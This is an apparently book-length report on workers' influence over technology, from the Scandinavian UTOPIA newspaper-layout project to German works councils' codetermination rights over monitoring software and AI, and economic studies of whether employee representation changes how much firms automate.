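*Setting the Stage for Design as Action* (Ehn, 1992) describes a requirement that came out of a mock-up. A typographer making up a page at the simulated workstation said that the screen should be big enough to show a full spread, the two facing pages that a reader sees together. The researchers knew this would cost a lot, because a tabloid spread at full size measures about 27 inches from corner to corner, and displays larger than 22 inches with more than 2,000 by 2,000 pixels were very expensive.

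Buying the cheaper, smaller screen would also have made it harder to leave the layout to typographers, who need to see the whole spread to decide where everything goes. Someone filling boxes in a fixed template can manage with a small screen because the template's designer has already balanced the page.

Some ideas came from the researchers, who knew what would soon be possible. One of the mock-ups was an empty box labelled "desktop laser printer". In 1982 such printers existed only in advanced research laboratories, and the typographers found the idea of a cheap one unreal. But the box reminded them of the proof machine they had used with lead type, so they could judge where a printer would fit into their work. They saw that one beside the workstation might do the same job better.

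Ehn reports that across the Scandinavian projects, most users found design work boring and some stopped coming. He also concedes that relying on traditional skills can get in the way of a radically new design.

### What happened to TIPS

The requirements were meant to show Liber what graphic workers wanted from a newspaper system and to give local unions a list of demands for bargaining with employers over any supplier's equipment.

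*Aftonbladet* ran a pilot version of the image-processing part of Liber's system, TIPS, in production, and the researchers studied the results. Several other newspapers also tried TIPS. It is unclear how many of the project's requirements Liber met, and the company never finished developing the system for the market. It ran short of capital and sold the rights to a firm interested mainly in image processing. That left no obvious backer for page make-up, which was closer to the typographers' trade.

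Ehn blames the shortage of money and technical expertise in small countries rather than the way the group designed the system. The history of numerical control, which had years of Air Force funding, supports him to some extent. But Liber would also have had to sell the system to newspaper owners, who might not have wanted what the union wanted. According to Göransdotter (2024), the unions feared that employers were moving towards layout tools that almost anyone could use, which would lower the value of skilled work and the wages for it. A system designed for experts would have had to make up for their higher pay with better pages or faster production. Liber sold TIPS too early for anyone to find out whether it could do this.

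### Desktop publishing

In 1985, as UTOPIA was ending, the American company Aldus released PageMaker, a page-layout program for Apple's Macintosh computer. Apple had begun selling a desktop laser printer earlier that year. With the program and the printer, someone with little training could set text, place pictures and print the result in an ordinary office, which became known as desktop publishing. UTOPIA's typographers had tried out a cardboard version of such a printer three years earlier, but Aldus designed PageMaker for a much wider group of users.

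Later programs, such as QuarkXPress, could lay out professional newspaper and magazine pages. Over the following years, many newspapers moved page make-up into the newsroom and closed their composing rooms. Page design remained a skilled job, but journalists and newly trained designers did much of it. The typographers' skill at cutting and pasting pages by hand lost most of its value.

UTOPIA designed its tools for people who already laid out newspaper pages. Göransdotter points out that the union's approach amounted to keeping unskilled workers out of the trade by making the software suitable only for experts. This was a reasonable aim for a union whose members were losing their jobs, but it did not serve a small charity that wanted to print its own newsletter, and no such organisation took part in the project. Workers who help to design a machine may improve it for themselves and still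 overlook people who would benefit from a different one.

The union also had difficulties with other newspaper staff. Once text and pictures were on a screen, either graphic workers or journalists could put them together, and each group had a reason to claim the work. Ehn says the project found technical and organisational arrangements that harmed neither profession and still produced good pages with reasonable efficiency. But he thought a lack of cooperation between the unions might be a bigger obstacle to the project's aims than newspaper owners, suppliers or the technology.

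### What graphic workers gained

The graphic workers in UTOPIA accepted the automation of newspaper page make-up and tried to improve the computers, whereas the union at the Örebro repair shop had got management to halt a planning system. Göransdotter notes that in its final report the project team hoped for industrial development and higher exports as well as good working conditions, much as employers and suppliers did.

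The project had its greatest influence on the choice of system, but only while Liber was developing TIPS. The graphic workers could tell an interested supplier what a page make-up system needed to do. Few workers' groups had had that opportunity. Newspapers that later bought standard layout software chose from products that the union had not helped to design.

The project did not change the organisation of work across the industry either. The waxed cards helped the group plan new ways of dividing tasks, but workers at each newspaper would have had to negotiate such a plan with managers and journalists. Ehn admits that skilled workers, union staff and researchers could not normally spend years designing tools together, even in Scandinavia.

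The strongest evidence that the project had a lasting benefit concerns jobs and bargaining. The final issue of its newsletter explained how to set requirements for new systems and how to negotiate over them. The union sent it to its members, who numbered about 50,000 according to Bødker and colleagues, although Göransdotter gives a print run of 45,000. Bødker and colleagues believe that union members came to understand the advantages and drawbacks of the technology at least as well as their employers did. Lundin cites an observer who found in 1990 that graphic workers in Sweden had kept their occupations to a considerably greater extent than those in English-speaking countries.

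It is hard to credit UTOPIA with much of that difference. Swedish unions were stronger to begin with and had the support of the codetermination act, advantages that would probably have protected many graphic workers even without the project. The requirements may have helped local unions use their rights more effectively, but measuring by how much would require comparing newspapers that used the requirements with newspapers that did not.

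### The method without the union

Bødker, the computer scientist Yngve Sundblad and others who had run UTOPIA said in 2000 that its main results were the experience and the methods, rather than the software. By then, software developers in many countries had adopted the idea of involving users early and letting them try out simple prototypes, or at least said they had.

In the 1980s the researchers had sided openly with the unions. Ehn insisted that taking part in design would not by itself make work more democratic. He thought unions also needed to investigate new technology independently and negotiate with management from a clearly separate position. By 2000 Bødker and colleagues said they had become "more of designers than of politicians". They now aimed for good relations between workers and managers, and looked for ways to make work more rewarding. Researchers from the tradition also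 helped Danish companies test consumer and industrial products, and worked with schoolchildren on storytelling machines.

A project at the Danish labour inspection service showed researchers what could go wrong when they worked for both sides. The service's managers supported the project, which adapted standard software to the staff's needs and trained them to maintain it. The new methods still influenced the organisation after the researchers had left. But the researchers had sometimes worked with a group of employees without much concern for that group's relations with the rest of the organisation. Bødker and colleagues reflected on how easily a friendly atmosphere could seduce everyone until questions of power came up.

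They also noted that Swedish unions were stronger than ever in the early 1980s, yet production hardly changed. Managers opposed the unions' ideas about work, and the unions opposed the managers' technology. By the late 1990s unions were weaker and unemployment had been very high, but production had changed in the direction workers had once proposed, with strong support from top managers. Companies had found that they could profit from employees' skills. Without an agreement, though, workers would have had little power to keep the new arrangements if managers changed their minds.

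Bødker and Kyng later criticised participatory design more sharply. In Andersen's summary, they objected that many projects had low technological ambitions, paid little attention to what would happen after the researchers left, and reduced politics to ethics. For example, a workshop on improving a screen will seldom address an employer's plan to use the software to cut staff.

TCO, a Swedish union confederation that represented 1.3 million professional and office employees, did manage to change computers on the market. It set standards for computer equipment and let manufacturers that met them use its label. Bødker and colleagues reported that more than 100 million people around the world had computers, or at least screens, with a TCO label, most of them without knowing that a union confederation was behind it. Because buyers wanted the label, manufacturers had a commercial reason to comply,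 and TCO didn't have to design or sell computers itself. This worked for properties that a laboratory could test on any screen, but a standard for leaving a typographer in charge of the layout would have been much harder to write.

### Participatory design of AI at work

Researchers have recently used similar methods for AI systems, usually without a union. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that most projects consulted the people affected but few gave them a share of control.

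In *Participatory Algorithmic Management* (2021), Lee, Nigam and colleagues asked 25 shift workers and three managers to compare and rank possible work schedules, then built models of their preferences from the answers. The workers wanted quite different hours but largely agreed on how to share out shifts fairly. This suggests that scheduling software could apply the same fairness rule to everyone while letting each worker set their own preferred hours. Many of the workers also felt more empowered afterwards. But the study only tested a way of collecting workers' views, and no employer had to follow them when scheduling shifts.

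In an earlier project, with an organisation that was ready to use the results, participation went further than a new screen or a training course and changed the rules that the software followed. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes this work with a service that carries surplus food from donors to charities. Staff, volunteers, donors and charities each trained a model of their own priorities by choosing between possible recipients for a donation. The models then voted on where each donation should go. This produced a fairer distribution than the staff's own decisions, and the exercise revealed inconsistencies in how the staff had been deciding.

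The food service was an easier case than a newspaper because it had no owners who stood to gain from replacing its staff with cheaper workers. In both studies, as in the OECD's experiment with a simulated system, participants were asked how an algorithm should work after someone else had decided to use one.

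## How German works councils' rights over technology work

German works councils have a right to be involved in decisions about new technology, whereas the graphic workers in UTOPIA could influence a page make-up system because a sympathetic supplier happened to be developing one. Employers must tell the council about new technology, discuss their plans with it, and in some cases wait for its consent. Its consent matters most for equipment that can monitor staff. If a machine threatens jobs, the council can usually get compensation for the people who lose them, but it cannot forbid the change.

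### Information, advice and alternative proposals

Section 80 of the Works Constitution Act, in the English translation published by the Federal Ministry of Justice, requires the employer to inform the works council fully and in good time, and to show it any document it needs for its duties. Under section 90, the employer must tell the council about plans for technical equipment, working procedures and jobs, and discuss the effects on employees early enough for objections to influence the plans.

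Companies with more than 100 permanent employees must also have a finance committee, which the council appoints. Managers must inform the committee about investment, plans to rationalise production and new working methods. This gives German councils the information about the firm's finances that Freeman and Lazear thought workers needed before they would make concessions in bad times.

Section 92a lets the council make its own proposals, including on production and investment. The employer must discuss them and explain any refusal, in writing if the workplace has more than 100 employees. Under this rule, Lucas Aerospace's managers would have had to discuss the workers' alternative plan, but they could still have rejected it. In a similar case, described in a paper published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, works councils drew up detailed plans for a low-cost production line that would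 have kept their site busier, and the law allowed management to disregard them.

Section 91 goes further, but few cases meet its conditions. If a change puts a special burden on employees and obviously contradicts established ergonomic findings, the council can demand measures to prevent, reduce or compensate for the burden. A packing line that makes people twist and bend all day might qualify, but a dull job at a screen probably would not.

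The employer has the final say on most of these matters. On others, a conciliation committee (which the Business Location Center calls an arbitration board) decides if the two sides cannot agree.

| Decision | What the council can do | Who decides if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to automate | Study the plans, object, propose alternatives | The employer |
| Which system | Refuse consent to equipment that can monitor staff | The conciliation committee |
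| How work is organised | Comment on new procedures; refuse consent to shift times and the principles of group work | The employer on procedures; the committee on the rest |
| The terms | Refuse consent to rules on monitoring data; demand retraining, and a compensation plan after major changes | The conciliation committee |

### Why most software counts as monitoring equipment

Section 87 lists the matters on which the employer needs the council's consent, including the introduction and use of equipment meant to monitor how employees behave or perform. German courts apply this rule well beyond cameras and time clocks. According to Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, a device only has to be objectively suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends. The courts have applied the rule to an Outlook calendar, an Excel spreadsheet, a company's Facebook page and a Twitter account.

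A shared calendar, for example, shows how an employee spends the day, even if the company bought it only to book meeting rooms. Most business software requires people to log in and stores what they do, so PwC's *Koalitionspaket Juli 2026* (2026) concludes that the rule covers nearly all IT systems. Employers largely accept this reading, even if they dislike it. Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper from a textile employers' association, advises that the rule covers any AI system that could even theoretically monitor staff. The paper mentions one exception, a Hamburg court ruling that there was no right to codetermination over employees' use of ChatGPT through private accounts.

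The Federal Labour Court sees the rule as protecting employees from unjustified and disproportionate intrusion into their personal rights, according to Ius Laboris, which objects that the court never weighs the employer's interests against theirs. But there is a practical argument for ignoring the employer's intentions. A warehouse may buy scanners to track stock and decide a year later to use the records against slow pickers. If the council's rights depended on the original purpose, it would have no say until the company already had a year of data. Covington notes that under the present rule, a newly elected council can claim codetermination over a system the employer installed before the council existed.

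The rule depends on what a device can record about people, so it can miss the machines that eliminate the most jobs. These machines may leave little human work to record. A welding robot that replaces ten welders may need no consent under this rule if it stores nothing about anyone's work, but a spreadsheet in which a supervisor records how many parts each remaining welder finishes does need consent.

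### One system, from first notice to agreement

Suppose the warehouse in the earlier example has 150 employees, which entitles them to a seven-member works council. Management wants a system that forecasts orders, writes the roster and sends pickers their tasks on handheld scanners.

The council should hear about the project while management is still comparing products. It can ask which scanner events each product stores, how long it keeps them and who can see them. If the forecasts use AI, the council can also bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense. Management alone decides whether to continue, but if it withholds documents, a labour court can order it to hand them over.

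The two sides then negotiate over the parts that need the council's consent. Forecasting the number of orders does not need it. But the scanners can record each picker's speed and the roster sets when shifts begin and end, so the company must reach agreement on both before using them. The council might accept the scanners if the software reports only team totals and managers promise not to use its data in disciplinary cases.

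If the employer and the works council agree, they sign a works agreement. It applies to every employee automatically, and employees cannot give up rights under it without the council's consent. Unless the two sides have arranged otherwise, either can end the agreement with three months' notice. Its rules on monitoring and shift times then stay in force until a new agreement replaces them, because the conciliation committee could impose rules on those matters. A voluntary promise to avoid dismissals normally lapses with the agreement.

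If the works council and the employer cannot agree, either side can take the matter to the conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and together they choose an independent chair. If they cannot agree on a chair, the labour court appoints one. The members vote first without the chair. If the vote is tied, they discuss the matter again and the chair votes too, so the chair's vote can decide what the scanners record.

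The committee must consider the interests of both the business and the employees. It might let the company keep individual records for a few days to trace missing parcels, and allow only team totals after that. Its ruling takes the place of an agreement between the two sides. The employer pays for the proceedings. Either side has two weeks to challenge the ruling in court on the ground that the committee exceeded its powers. The council may not call a strike at any stage. In Sweden, by contrast, the employer could usually decide alone once talks had failed.

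If management switches on the scanners without waiting, the council can ask the labour court for an injunction to stop their use until the two sides have completed the procedure. The judge has to decide only whether the company needed consent and failed to get it, not whether the scanners are a good idea. According to Covington, a court may also find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system.

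### When the machine threatens jobs

The same system might eliminate three planners' jobs, and the council has much less power over job losses. The employer must consult it before every dismissal, and a notice given without consultation is void. The council can object if, for example, a planner could do another job at the company after reasonable retraining. If the planner then sues, the company must normally keep employing them until the court makes a final decision. These rules may save a particular planner's job, but they do not prevent the company from using software to write the roster.

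For larger changes, sections 111 and 112 apply in companies with more than 20 employees when a change could seriously harm a large part of the staff. Closing a department or introducing entirely new working methods can count. The employer and works council must negotiate a reconciliation of interests, which covers whether, when and how the change will happen, and a social plan, which compensates employees for lost income and other costs. The conciliation committee can impose a social plan, but it can only mediate over the change itself.

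Suppose an insurer with 1,000 employees wants software to do the work of 150 claims staff, who cost €60,000 a year each, or €9 million in total. If the software costs €6 million a year, the insurer saves €3 million a year. A social plan that paid an average of €30,000 to each person would cost €4.5 million, which the insurer would recover in 18 months, so it would probably go ahead. If the software cost €8.5 million a year, recovering the same payments would take nine years, and the insurer might well keep its staff.

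The council can therefore discourage automation that saves little, though it has no veto. Compensation is one way German law makes firms bear part of displaced workers' losses, as Findeisen and colleagues describe. But the committee must not place an unreasonable financial burden on the company or endanger the remaining jobs, so compensation will rarely stop a very profitable project.

The committee cannot normally impose a social plan on a company in its first four years. If the change consists only of cutting staff, the committee can impose a plan only if the employer is dismissing a minimum number of people, which is 100 in a workplace of 1,000. This minimum does not apply if the dismissals are part of a wider change, such as introducing entirely new working methods, so a council has reason to argue that new software changes how people work.

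An employer that skips the talks on reconciling interests may have to compensate the employees it dismisses. According to Covington, it is controversial whether a court can also stop the change until the talks are over. A court can, however, stop an employer from introducing monitoring equipment without the council's agreement.

### Outside experts and the 2021 reform

The Works Council Modernisation Act took effect on 18 June 2021. *Germany's Works Constitution Act*, a summary by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, says the 2021 law was meant to make councils' work easier and extend their codetermination rights. The law's new rules on AI mainly improve councils' access to information and advice.

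Councils could already call in experts when their duties required it, but employers could dispute the need. Since 2021 the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The council must still agree the details with the employer, so they may still disagree about the choice of expert and the fee. They can also appoint a permanent expert to avoid repeating the argument for each new program.

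The reform also added AI to the working procedures that employers must tell councils about at the planning stage. Under another clause, guidelines for hiring, transferring and dismissing people still need the council's consent if employers use AI to help draft them. The reform created a codetermination right over how people do mobile work, but none over AI as such.

Expert help can still matter a great deal, as it did for the repair shop's union at Örebro. An expert could similarly help a German council find out that a supplier's product works without individual speed records. The expert has less to offer if management has already decided to replace the staff and only the social plan is left to negotiate.

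### How many employees have a council

All these rights depend on employees electing a council, and no authority sets one up unless they ask. Three employees, or a union with members in the workplace, can call a meeting to start an election. If the meeting fails to appoint an electoral board, three employees or the union can ask the labour court to appoint one.

*Tarifbindung und betriebliche Interessenvertretung* (Hohendanner and Kohaut 2025) reports results from an annual survey of German workplaces. In private firms with at least five employees, 49 per cent of employees had a works council in 1996, 41 per cent in 2015 and 37 per cent in 2024. Councils are concentrated in large workplaces, so only 7 per cent of these workplaces had one in 2024. In 2015 they covered about 9 per cent of employees in small plants and 89 per cent in large ones. The 2024 figures by size, which include the public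 sector, range from 2 per cent in workplaces with five to nine employees to 84 per cent in those with more than 200.

Coverage also varies widely by industry. Among workplaces with at least five employees, councils covered 75 per cent of employees in finance and insurance, 40 per cent in transport and storage, and 17 per cent in retail. Shop assistants are therefore much less likely than insurance clerks to have a say when their employer introduces scheduling software.

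Employers sometimes obstruct works council elections, mainly when employees try to elect their first council, according to the law professor Martina Benecke's *Rechtspolitische Vorschläge zur Weiterentwicklung des BetrVG* (2026). Organisers have some protection against dismissal, and obstruction can be a criminal offence. The 2021 reform was also meant to help, according to Deloitte's *Reform of the works constitution law through the Betriebsrätemodernisierungsgesetz*, and it extended a simpler election procedure to workplaces with up to 100 voters. Yet works council coverage was lower in 2024 than in 2021.

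Obstruction may explain only part of the decline. The survey counts the councils that exist, so it cannot show how many attempts to form one employers have stopped. Coverage would also fall if jobs moved to industries and small firms where councils have always been rare, or if older members retired and nobody wanted to replace them.

### What employers and unions want to change

Employers complain that councils' rights over software are too broad and cause delay. The law firm Orrick's *German Government Reform Package* (2026) says that IT codetermination often creates a lot of administrative work and can hold up digital projects. *Flexibilisierung der Personalarbeit* (2026), from the Bavarian employers' association vbw, calls for deadlines in codetermination procedures and no new rights for councils. In September 2026, employers also asked for limits on councils' involvement in crises and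 restructuring, dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026) reported. The metalworkers' union IG Metall rejected the proposals.

The court cases clearly show how broad the monitoring rule is, but it is harder to judge how much the delays cost. Lawyers who advise employers mostly see difficult disputes, which may not be typical of ordinary software purchases.

Unions and their allies complain that councils have too little say over jobs and planning. The Bundestag paper argues that councils often have only a right to information or consultation on questions about a company's future, and calls for much wider codetermination. *Antrag B03* (2026), a motion to the congress of the German trade union confederation (DGB), would instead give employees a say through supervisory boards, whose approval companies would need for site closures, investments and changes in the organisation of work. Ernesto Klengel, a legal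 scholar at the unions' research foundation, thinks that individual councils cannot deal with the risks of AI and need standards that apply beyond a single company (*Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, 2026).

Councils can use their strong rights over monitoring to partly make up for their weak rights over jobs. Suppose a company loses €50,000 for each month it waits for new software, and a ruling from the conciliation committee would take four months. Settling at once would save the company up to €200,000, so it might offer the council retraining or a job guarantee in return for quick consent. The committee could not order a job guarantee in a dispute about monitoring. Freeman and Lazear reported similar trades over holiday dates. Deadlines for the committee would save employers time but reduce what councils could ask for in such a bargain.

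In July 2026 the governing parties responded to part of the employers' complaint. The Bundesregierung's *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung* (2026) promises to make it simpler and faster to introduce software and updates while respecting councils' codetermination rights. The government asked employers and unions to propose how to do this. By December they had agreed on a joint position on AI's opportunities for the economy, but *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that they had not agreed on the role of codetermination.

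## Whether employee representation changes how much firms automate

Economists have compared thousands of workplaces with and without works councils or other forms of employee representation to find out whether these delay new technology, as German employers complain. In most studies they counted only the machines, but in a few they also recorded which machines firms bought and what happened to the workers.

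### Why a simple comparison misleads

German plants with robots are more likely to have a works council. Findeisen and colleagues report that 52 per cent of plants that already used robots in 2014 had a works council, compared with 43 per cent of plants that bought their first robots between 2015 and 2018 and 24 per cent of manufacturing plants that used no robots in those years.

Large plants are more likely to have both works councils and robots, so a correlation between the two does not show that councils encourage robots. The typical plant with robots had roughly 100 employees, compared with about 24 at the typical manufacturing plant without them.

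Workplaces with employee representation differ from others in ways that also affect what technology they buy, which economists call the selection problem. Researchers can compare plants of the same size in the same industry, but they cannot observe every relevant difference. Competent managers, for example, may invest early and also get on well with a works council.

Plans to automate can also lead to a works council, because employees who hear that management is planning to restructure may elect one to protect themselves. Genz and colleagues checked for this by repeating their analysis using only establishments founded before 1996 and councils that also dated from before then. The results hardly changed, so recent worries about digital technology probably do not explain them.

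### How many machines

The robot figures come from an annual survey of about 15,000 German workplaces, which asked in 2019 about robots used since 2014. After allowing for size, industry, the plant's age and its share of highly qualified staff, Findeisen and colleagues found that plants with councils were 0.4 percentage points less likely to buy a first robot. They concluded that councils do not hinder robot adoption, because a gap this small could easily be chance.

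That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Only 1.6 per cent of plants bought a first robot in those years, and the margin of error for the effect of a council runs from 1.2 percentage points fewer to 0.4 more. Councils might have cut first purchases by three-quarters or raised them by a quarter. A comparison of all robot users, old and new, is more precise, but plants with councils could still have had about a third fewer users or nearly a third more. Plants that bought their first robots had about the same number of robots per worker with or without a council.

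Genz and colleagues found that workplaces with a works council were slightly less well equipped with new technology. They used the 2016 round of the same survey, which covered a much broader group of technologies, from autonomous robots to cloud services and online platforms. Managers rated from 1 to 10 how intensively their workplace had considered these technologies and how well equipped it was compared with others in its industry.

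In the raw answers, workplaces with councils seemed to be ahead, as only 11 per cent had not considered digital technology at all, compared with 27 per cent of the others. After adjusting for size and many other characteristics, Genz and colleagues found that managers with a council rated their equipment at 5.8 on average, compared with 6.1 for managers without one. The gap remained when they gave more weight to workplaces without councils that resembled those with councils. But they found no reliable difference in how intensively managers had considered the technology.

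This pattern fits delay better than hold-up. A firm that expected its workers to capture the return on new software through bargaining would have little reason to study it. These managers had thought about digital technology as much as anyone else but had installed a little less of it, as one would expect if they needed a council's consent for most software. The measure is crude, though. A manager whose plant has a council may rate the plant too harshly by comparing it with large, well-equipped rivals. Genz and colleagues draw no causal conclusion.

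Long deadlocks seem to be rare. Schneider, Stettes and Vogel (2019) found in *Betriebliche Arbeitsbeziehungen und Transformationsprozesse* that in 2018 more than 90 per cent of managements had either agreed with their works council from the start or found a joint solution. Finding a joint solution may still take months, and the figure does not show how long it took.

In the German Economic Institute's 2022 company survey, firms with and without employee representation had recently introduced about the same number of digital technologies (German Economic Institute 2024). The institute, which has close ties to employers' associations, concluded that digital change does not require more works councils or stronger rights for them. The result counts equally against some employers' claim that councils hold up digital projects. But a simple count gives a chatbot in one office the same weight as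 a new system for an entire warehouse, so councils could affect how widely firms use a technology without affecting the count.

European workplaces with employee representation use slightly more technology than those without it. Belloc and colleagues used a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 establishments with at least ten employees, a quarter of which had a union, works council or similar body. Overall, 7 per cent of establishments used robots and 45 per cent used data analytics. Within the same country and industry, establishments with representation were 7 percentage points more likely to use robots and 15 points more likely to use data analytics. Allowing for size, age, workforce and market conditions reduced these gaps to 1.4 and 3.8 points, so these factors accounted for most of the original difference. Characteristics that the survey did not record might explain the rest.

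Robots and data analytics were more common where managers said representatives had real influence over training, working hours or the organisation of work. Where representatives had little influence over training or working hours, the use of technology was much the same as in establishments with no representatives. This supports the idea that giving employees a say makes machines more useful, although managers who like to involve their staff may also like to try new equipment.

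The European data give less support to the idea that firms buy machines to escape expensive or rebellious workers. The link between representation and technology appeared only in industries and countries where employers and unions settle most wages above company level, which leaves local representatives less influence over pay. Presidente had found more robots in industries with more strikes in the past, but when Belloc and colleagues controlled for recent strikes at each establishment, the link between representation and robots stayed the same.

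### The Italian threshold

Italian law allows a better test because management in firms with more than 15 employees must accept a representative body if the workers ask for one. A firm with 17 employees is otherwise much like a firm with 14, so a jump in investment at the threshold could show the effect of representation. Belloc and colleagues compared 1,170 firms just above the threshold with 1,242 just below it, all with roughly 10 to 20 employees. They used each firm's size in 2015 and its investments from 2015 to 2017.

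Firms above the threshold were 9 percentage points more likely to have a representative body. They were 0.7 points more likely to invest in robots, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and 5.7 points more likely to invest in advanced digital tools, such as big data analytics, connected devices and cybersecurity. The robot result is weak evidence either way, because firms this small seldom buy robots. Even in the full sample, which included much larger firms, only 1.3 per cent had invested in them.

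The result for digital tools is suspiciously large. For every 100 firms, about nine more had a representative body above the threshold than below it, and about six more bought digital tools. If the bodies alone were responsible, roughly six in ten of those additional bodies would have led a firm to buy tools it would not otherwise have bought. When Belloc and colleagues left out the firms closest to the threshold, they still estimated an effect of 32 percentage points per additional body, with a wide margin of error.

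Other rules change at 15 employees. Larger firms can use a state scheme that tops up wages during a restructuring, and many of their longer-serving staff have stronger protection against dismissal. An employer who cannot easily replace people may buy software that makes them more productive, whether or not staff have representatives. Belloc and colleagues accept that their estimate may combine the effects of representation and dismissal rules. When they allowed for investment to rise steadily with firm size on each side of the threshold, the effect on digital tools fell to 1 point and the effect on robots rose to 1.5. Neither calculation shows that representation discouraged investment.

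### Seats on company boards

The best evidence against hold-up comes from a study of supervisory boards, which appoint and oversee management. Before August 1994, German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on these boards. A reform removed the requirement for smaller corporations founded after that date, but older ones had to keep the worker seats. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Jäger, Schoefer and Heining compared corporations founded shortly before and after the reform. The founding date had nothing to do with how well a company got on with its staff, so selection is much less of a problem than in the studies of works councils.

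The study found that board seats for workers had no effect on wages, and that companies with them invested at least as much in buildings and equipment, and possibly more. Hold-up theory predicts higher wages and less investment. Worker representatives with a third of the seats can be outvoted, so the study is not evidence of what would happen if they could block a purchase. It also did not count robots or software separately.

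Other research does find the pattern that hold-up predicts. Belloc and colleagues cite Cardullo and co-authors (2015), who found that unions reduced investment most in industries whose equipment is hard to resell. This effect may depend on power over pay, since unions can strike for a share of the return on a new machine and German works councils cannot.

### Why the counts disagree

The studies of workplace representation measured different things at different times.

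| Study | Period | Technology | Workplaces | Difference where workers had representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findeisen and colleagues | 2015–18 | First industrial robots | German plants | 0.4 points fewer buyers, possibly chance |
| Genz and colleagues | 2016 | Digital technology, as rated by managers | Private German workplaces with 5 or more employees | Rating 0.3 lower out of 10 |
| German Economic Institute | 2022 | Number of new digital technologies | German companies | No significant difference |
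| Belloc and colleagues, Europe | 2019 | Robots and data analytics | Establishments with 10 or more employees | 1.4 points more robot users, 3.8 more for analytics |
| Belloc and colleagues, Italy | 2015–17 | Robots and digital tools | Firms with about 10 to 20 employees | Robots unclear, 5.7 points more buyers of digital tools |

The findings differ most clearly on digital technology, which representation seems to reduce slightly in Germany and increase slightly elsewhere. The law may explain some of this difference, because a German council can delay software that could monitor staff, while representatives in many other countries can only give an opinion. If so, German councils should delay software more than robots that record nothing about people, and the German results for robots and digital equipment are compatible with that. But no study in the table compares similar firms under weaker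 and stronger legal rights.

The questions differed too. Establishments in the European survey reported whether they used data analytics, a term vague enough to include fairly ordinary software. Managers in the German survey said whether they were ahead of or behind their industry. A factory could use data analytics and still be rated below its competitors by its managers, so both results could be correct.

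Timing might also explain why the gap that Genz and colleagues found does not appear in the later survey. In 2016, many German works councils were dealing with cloud software for the first time. By 2022, most had been through several such purchases, and the pandemic had forced firms to introduce new tools quickly. A council that has already agreed general rules on staff data can approve the next program faster. However, the two surveys' questions differed so much that the comparison is loose.

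None of these results fits a strong version of hold-up, but they do not show that employee representation leaves the number of machines unchanged. Robot purchases are so rare that even a survey of thousands of plants includes only a few hundred buyers, so a moderate effect could go undetected.

### Which machines

The claim that firms with works councils buy better robots is based on 187 plants that had recently bought their first robots. Findeisen and colleagues knew how many of each plant's robots cost less than €50,000 and how many worked behind a fence. Fenced robots are usually large, versatile and powerful, and would be dangerous to anyone nearby. On average, they made up 68 per cent of a plant's robots. Their share was 17 percentage points higher in plants with councils, after adjusting for size and industry. The share of cheap robots was 9 points lower, but that difference could be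 due to chance.

Before buying robots, plants with councils also had about 12 per cent higher value added per worker than similar plants without councils. Afterwards the gap was about 30 per cent. Findeisen and colleagues attribute this to the cost of displacing workers where there is a council. One of the three economists, Oliver Schlenker of the Mannheim research institute ZEW, also says in its article *Technologisation* that councils help to ensure that firms choose suitable robots.

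The evidence for this explanation is thin. Given the margin of error, the 17-point difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to 33 points. The productivity gap before the purchase is estimated so imprecisely that it may already have been as large as the gap afterwards, in which case the robots did not widen it. Findeisen and colleagues present these figures as descriptive and do not claim that the councils caused the differences.

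A more productive robot may not be better for workers. The cheaper robots are more often collaborative ones, which share a task with a person, for example by holding a heavy part while a fitter bolts it in place. Unions that want machines to serve as tools for skilled workers, as the Nordic graphic workers did, might prefer collaborative robots. A fenced robot can take over the whole job and needs few people to run it, so an employer worried about hold-up might choose one. The survey did not record what each council asked for before the purchase, which a researcher would need to know to tell these explanations apart.

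There is better evidence that representatives care which tasks a machine takes over. In German workplaces with no physically demanding jobs, Genz and colleagues found that managers with a works council rated their digital equipment at 5.9, compared with 6.3 for those without one. Where every job was physically demanding, the ratings were 5.7 with a council and 5.6 without. This second group had only 46 workplaces, and the pattern for equipment faded once workplaces with and without councils were made more alike. The pattern remained for how intensively managers had considered the technology. Belloc and colleagues found something similar across Europe, where representation was associated with more robots mainly in industries with a lot of unpleasant and physically demanding work. Both results fit the view that workers accept machines that do heavy lifting more readily than machines that plan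 their work.

In *Contested Transparency*, Belloc, Burdin and colleagues used data on more than 21,000 European establishments and found that digital monitoring was more common in those with employee representation. This is surprising, since representatives might be expected to resist monitoring more than any other technology. A comparison of firms on either side of legal size thresholds for representation gave the same result. The researchers suggest that workers react less badly to monitoring when their representatives can limit how managers use the data. This makes the software more worthwhile to buy, even though the same limits make it less useful for disciplining people.

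In an exploratory analysis, Belloc and colleagues also found that establishments with digital monitoring changed their production processes more often, especially if they had representatives and many employees who solved unfamiliar problems at work. A warehouse might use scanner records to find a badly placed shelf instead of a slow picker. If firms with representation use monitoring this way, their employees have changed the terms and perhaps the organisation of work, while the firms have bought more of the technology. But the survey did not cover what rules applied to the data, and some employees may have elected representatives because their employer had started to monitor them.

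### Following workers after the robots arrive

The effects on existing staff are easier to measure, because official records show where people work and what they earn. Findeisen and colleagues linked their survey to these records and picked out production workers aged 25 to 60 who had been at a plant for at least two years when it bought its first robots. They matched each one with a worker at a plant without robots who had the same sex, contract type, broad occupation and industry, and similar pay and experience. Either both plants had a works council or neither did. This gave them 17,721 workers in 718 plants.

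They then used a triple-difference method, which combines three comparisons. In a hypothetical example, everyone starts out earning €100 a day. In plants without councils, pay rises to €101 if the plant buys robots and €104.50 if it does not, a gap of €3.50. In plants with councils, pay rises to €104 in both cases, so there is no gap. The difference between the two gaps, €3.50, is the estimated effect of councils on pay when robots arrive.

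Following the same people over time removes fixed differences between them, such as talent, and comparing them with matched workers removes changes that would have happened without robots. Comparing plants with and without councils then shows whether workers with representation fared differently. The method works only if the other changes that come with buying robots are similar in both kinds of plant. If plants with councils mostly bought robots to expand and the others mostly bought them to cut costs, the method would wrongly attribute the better outcome to the council.

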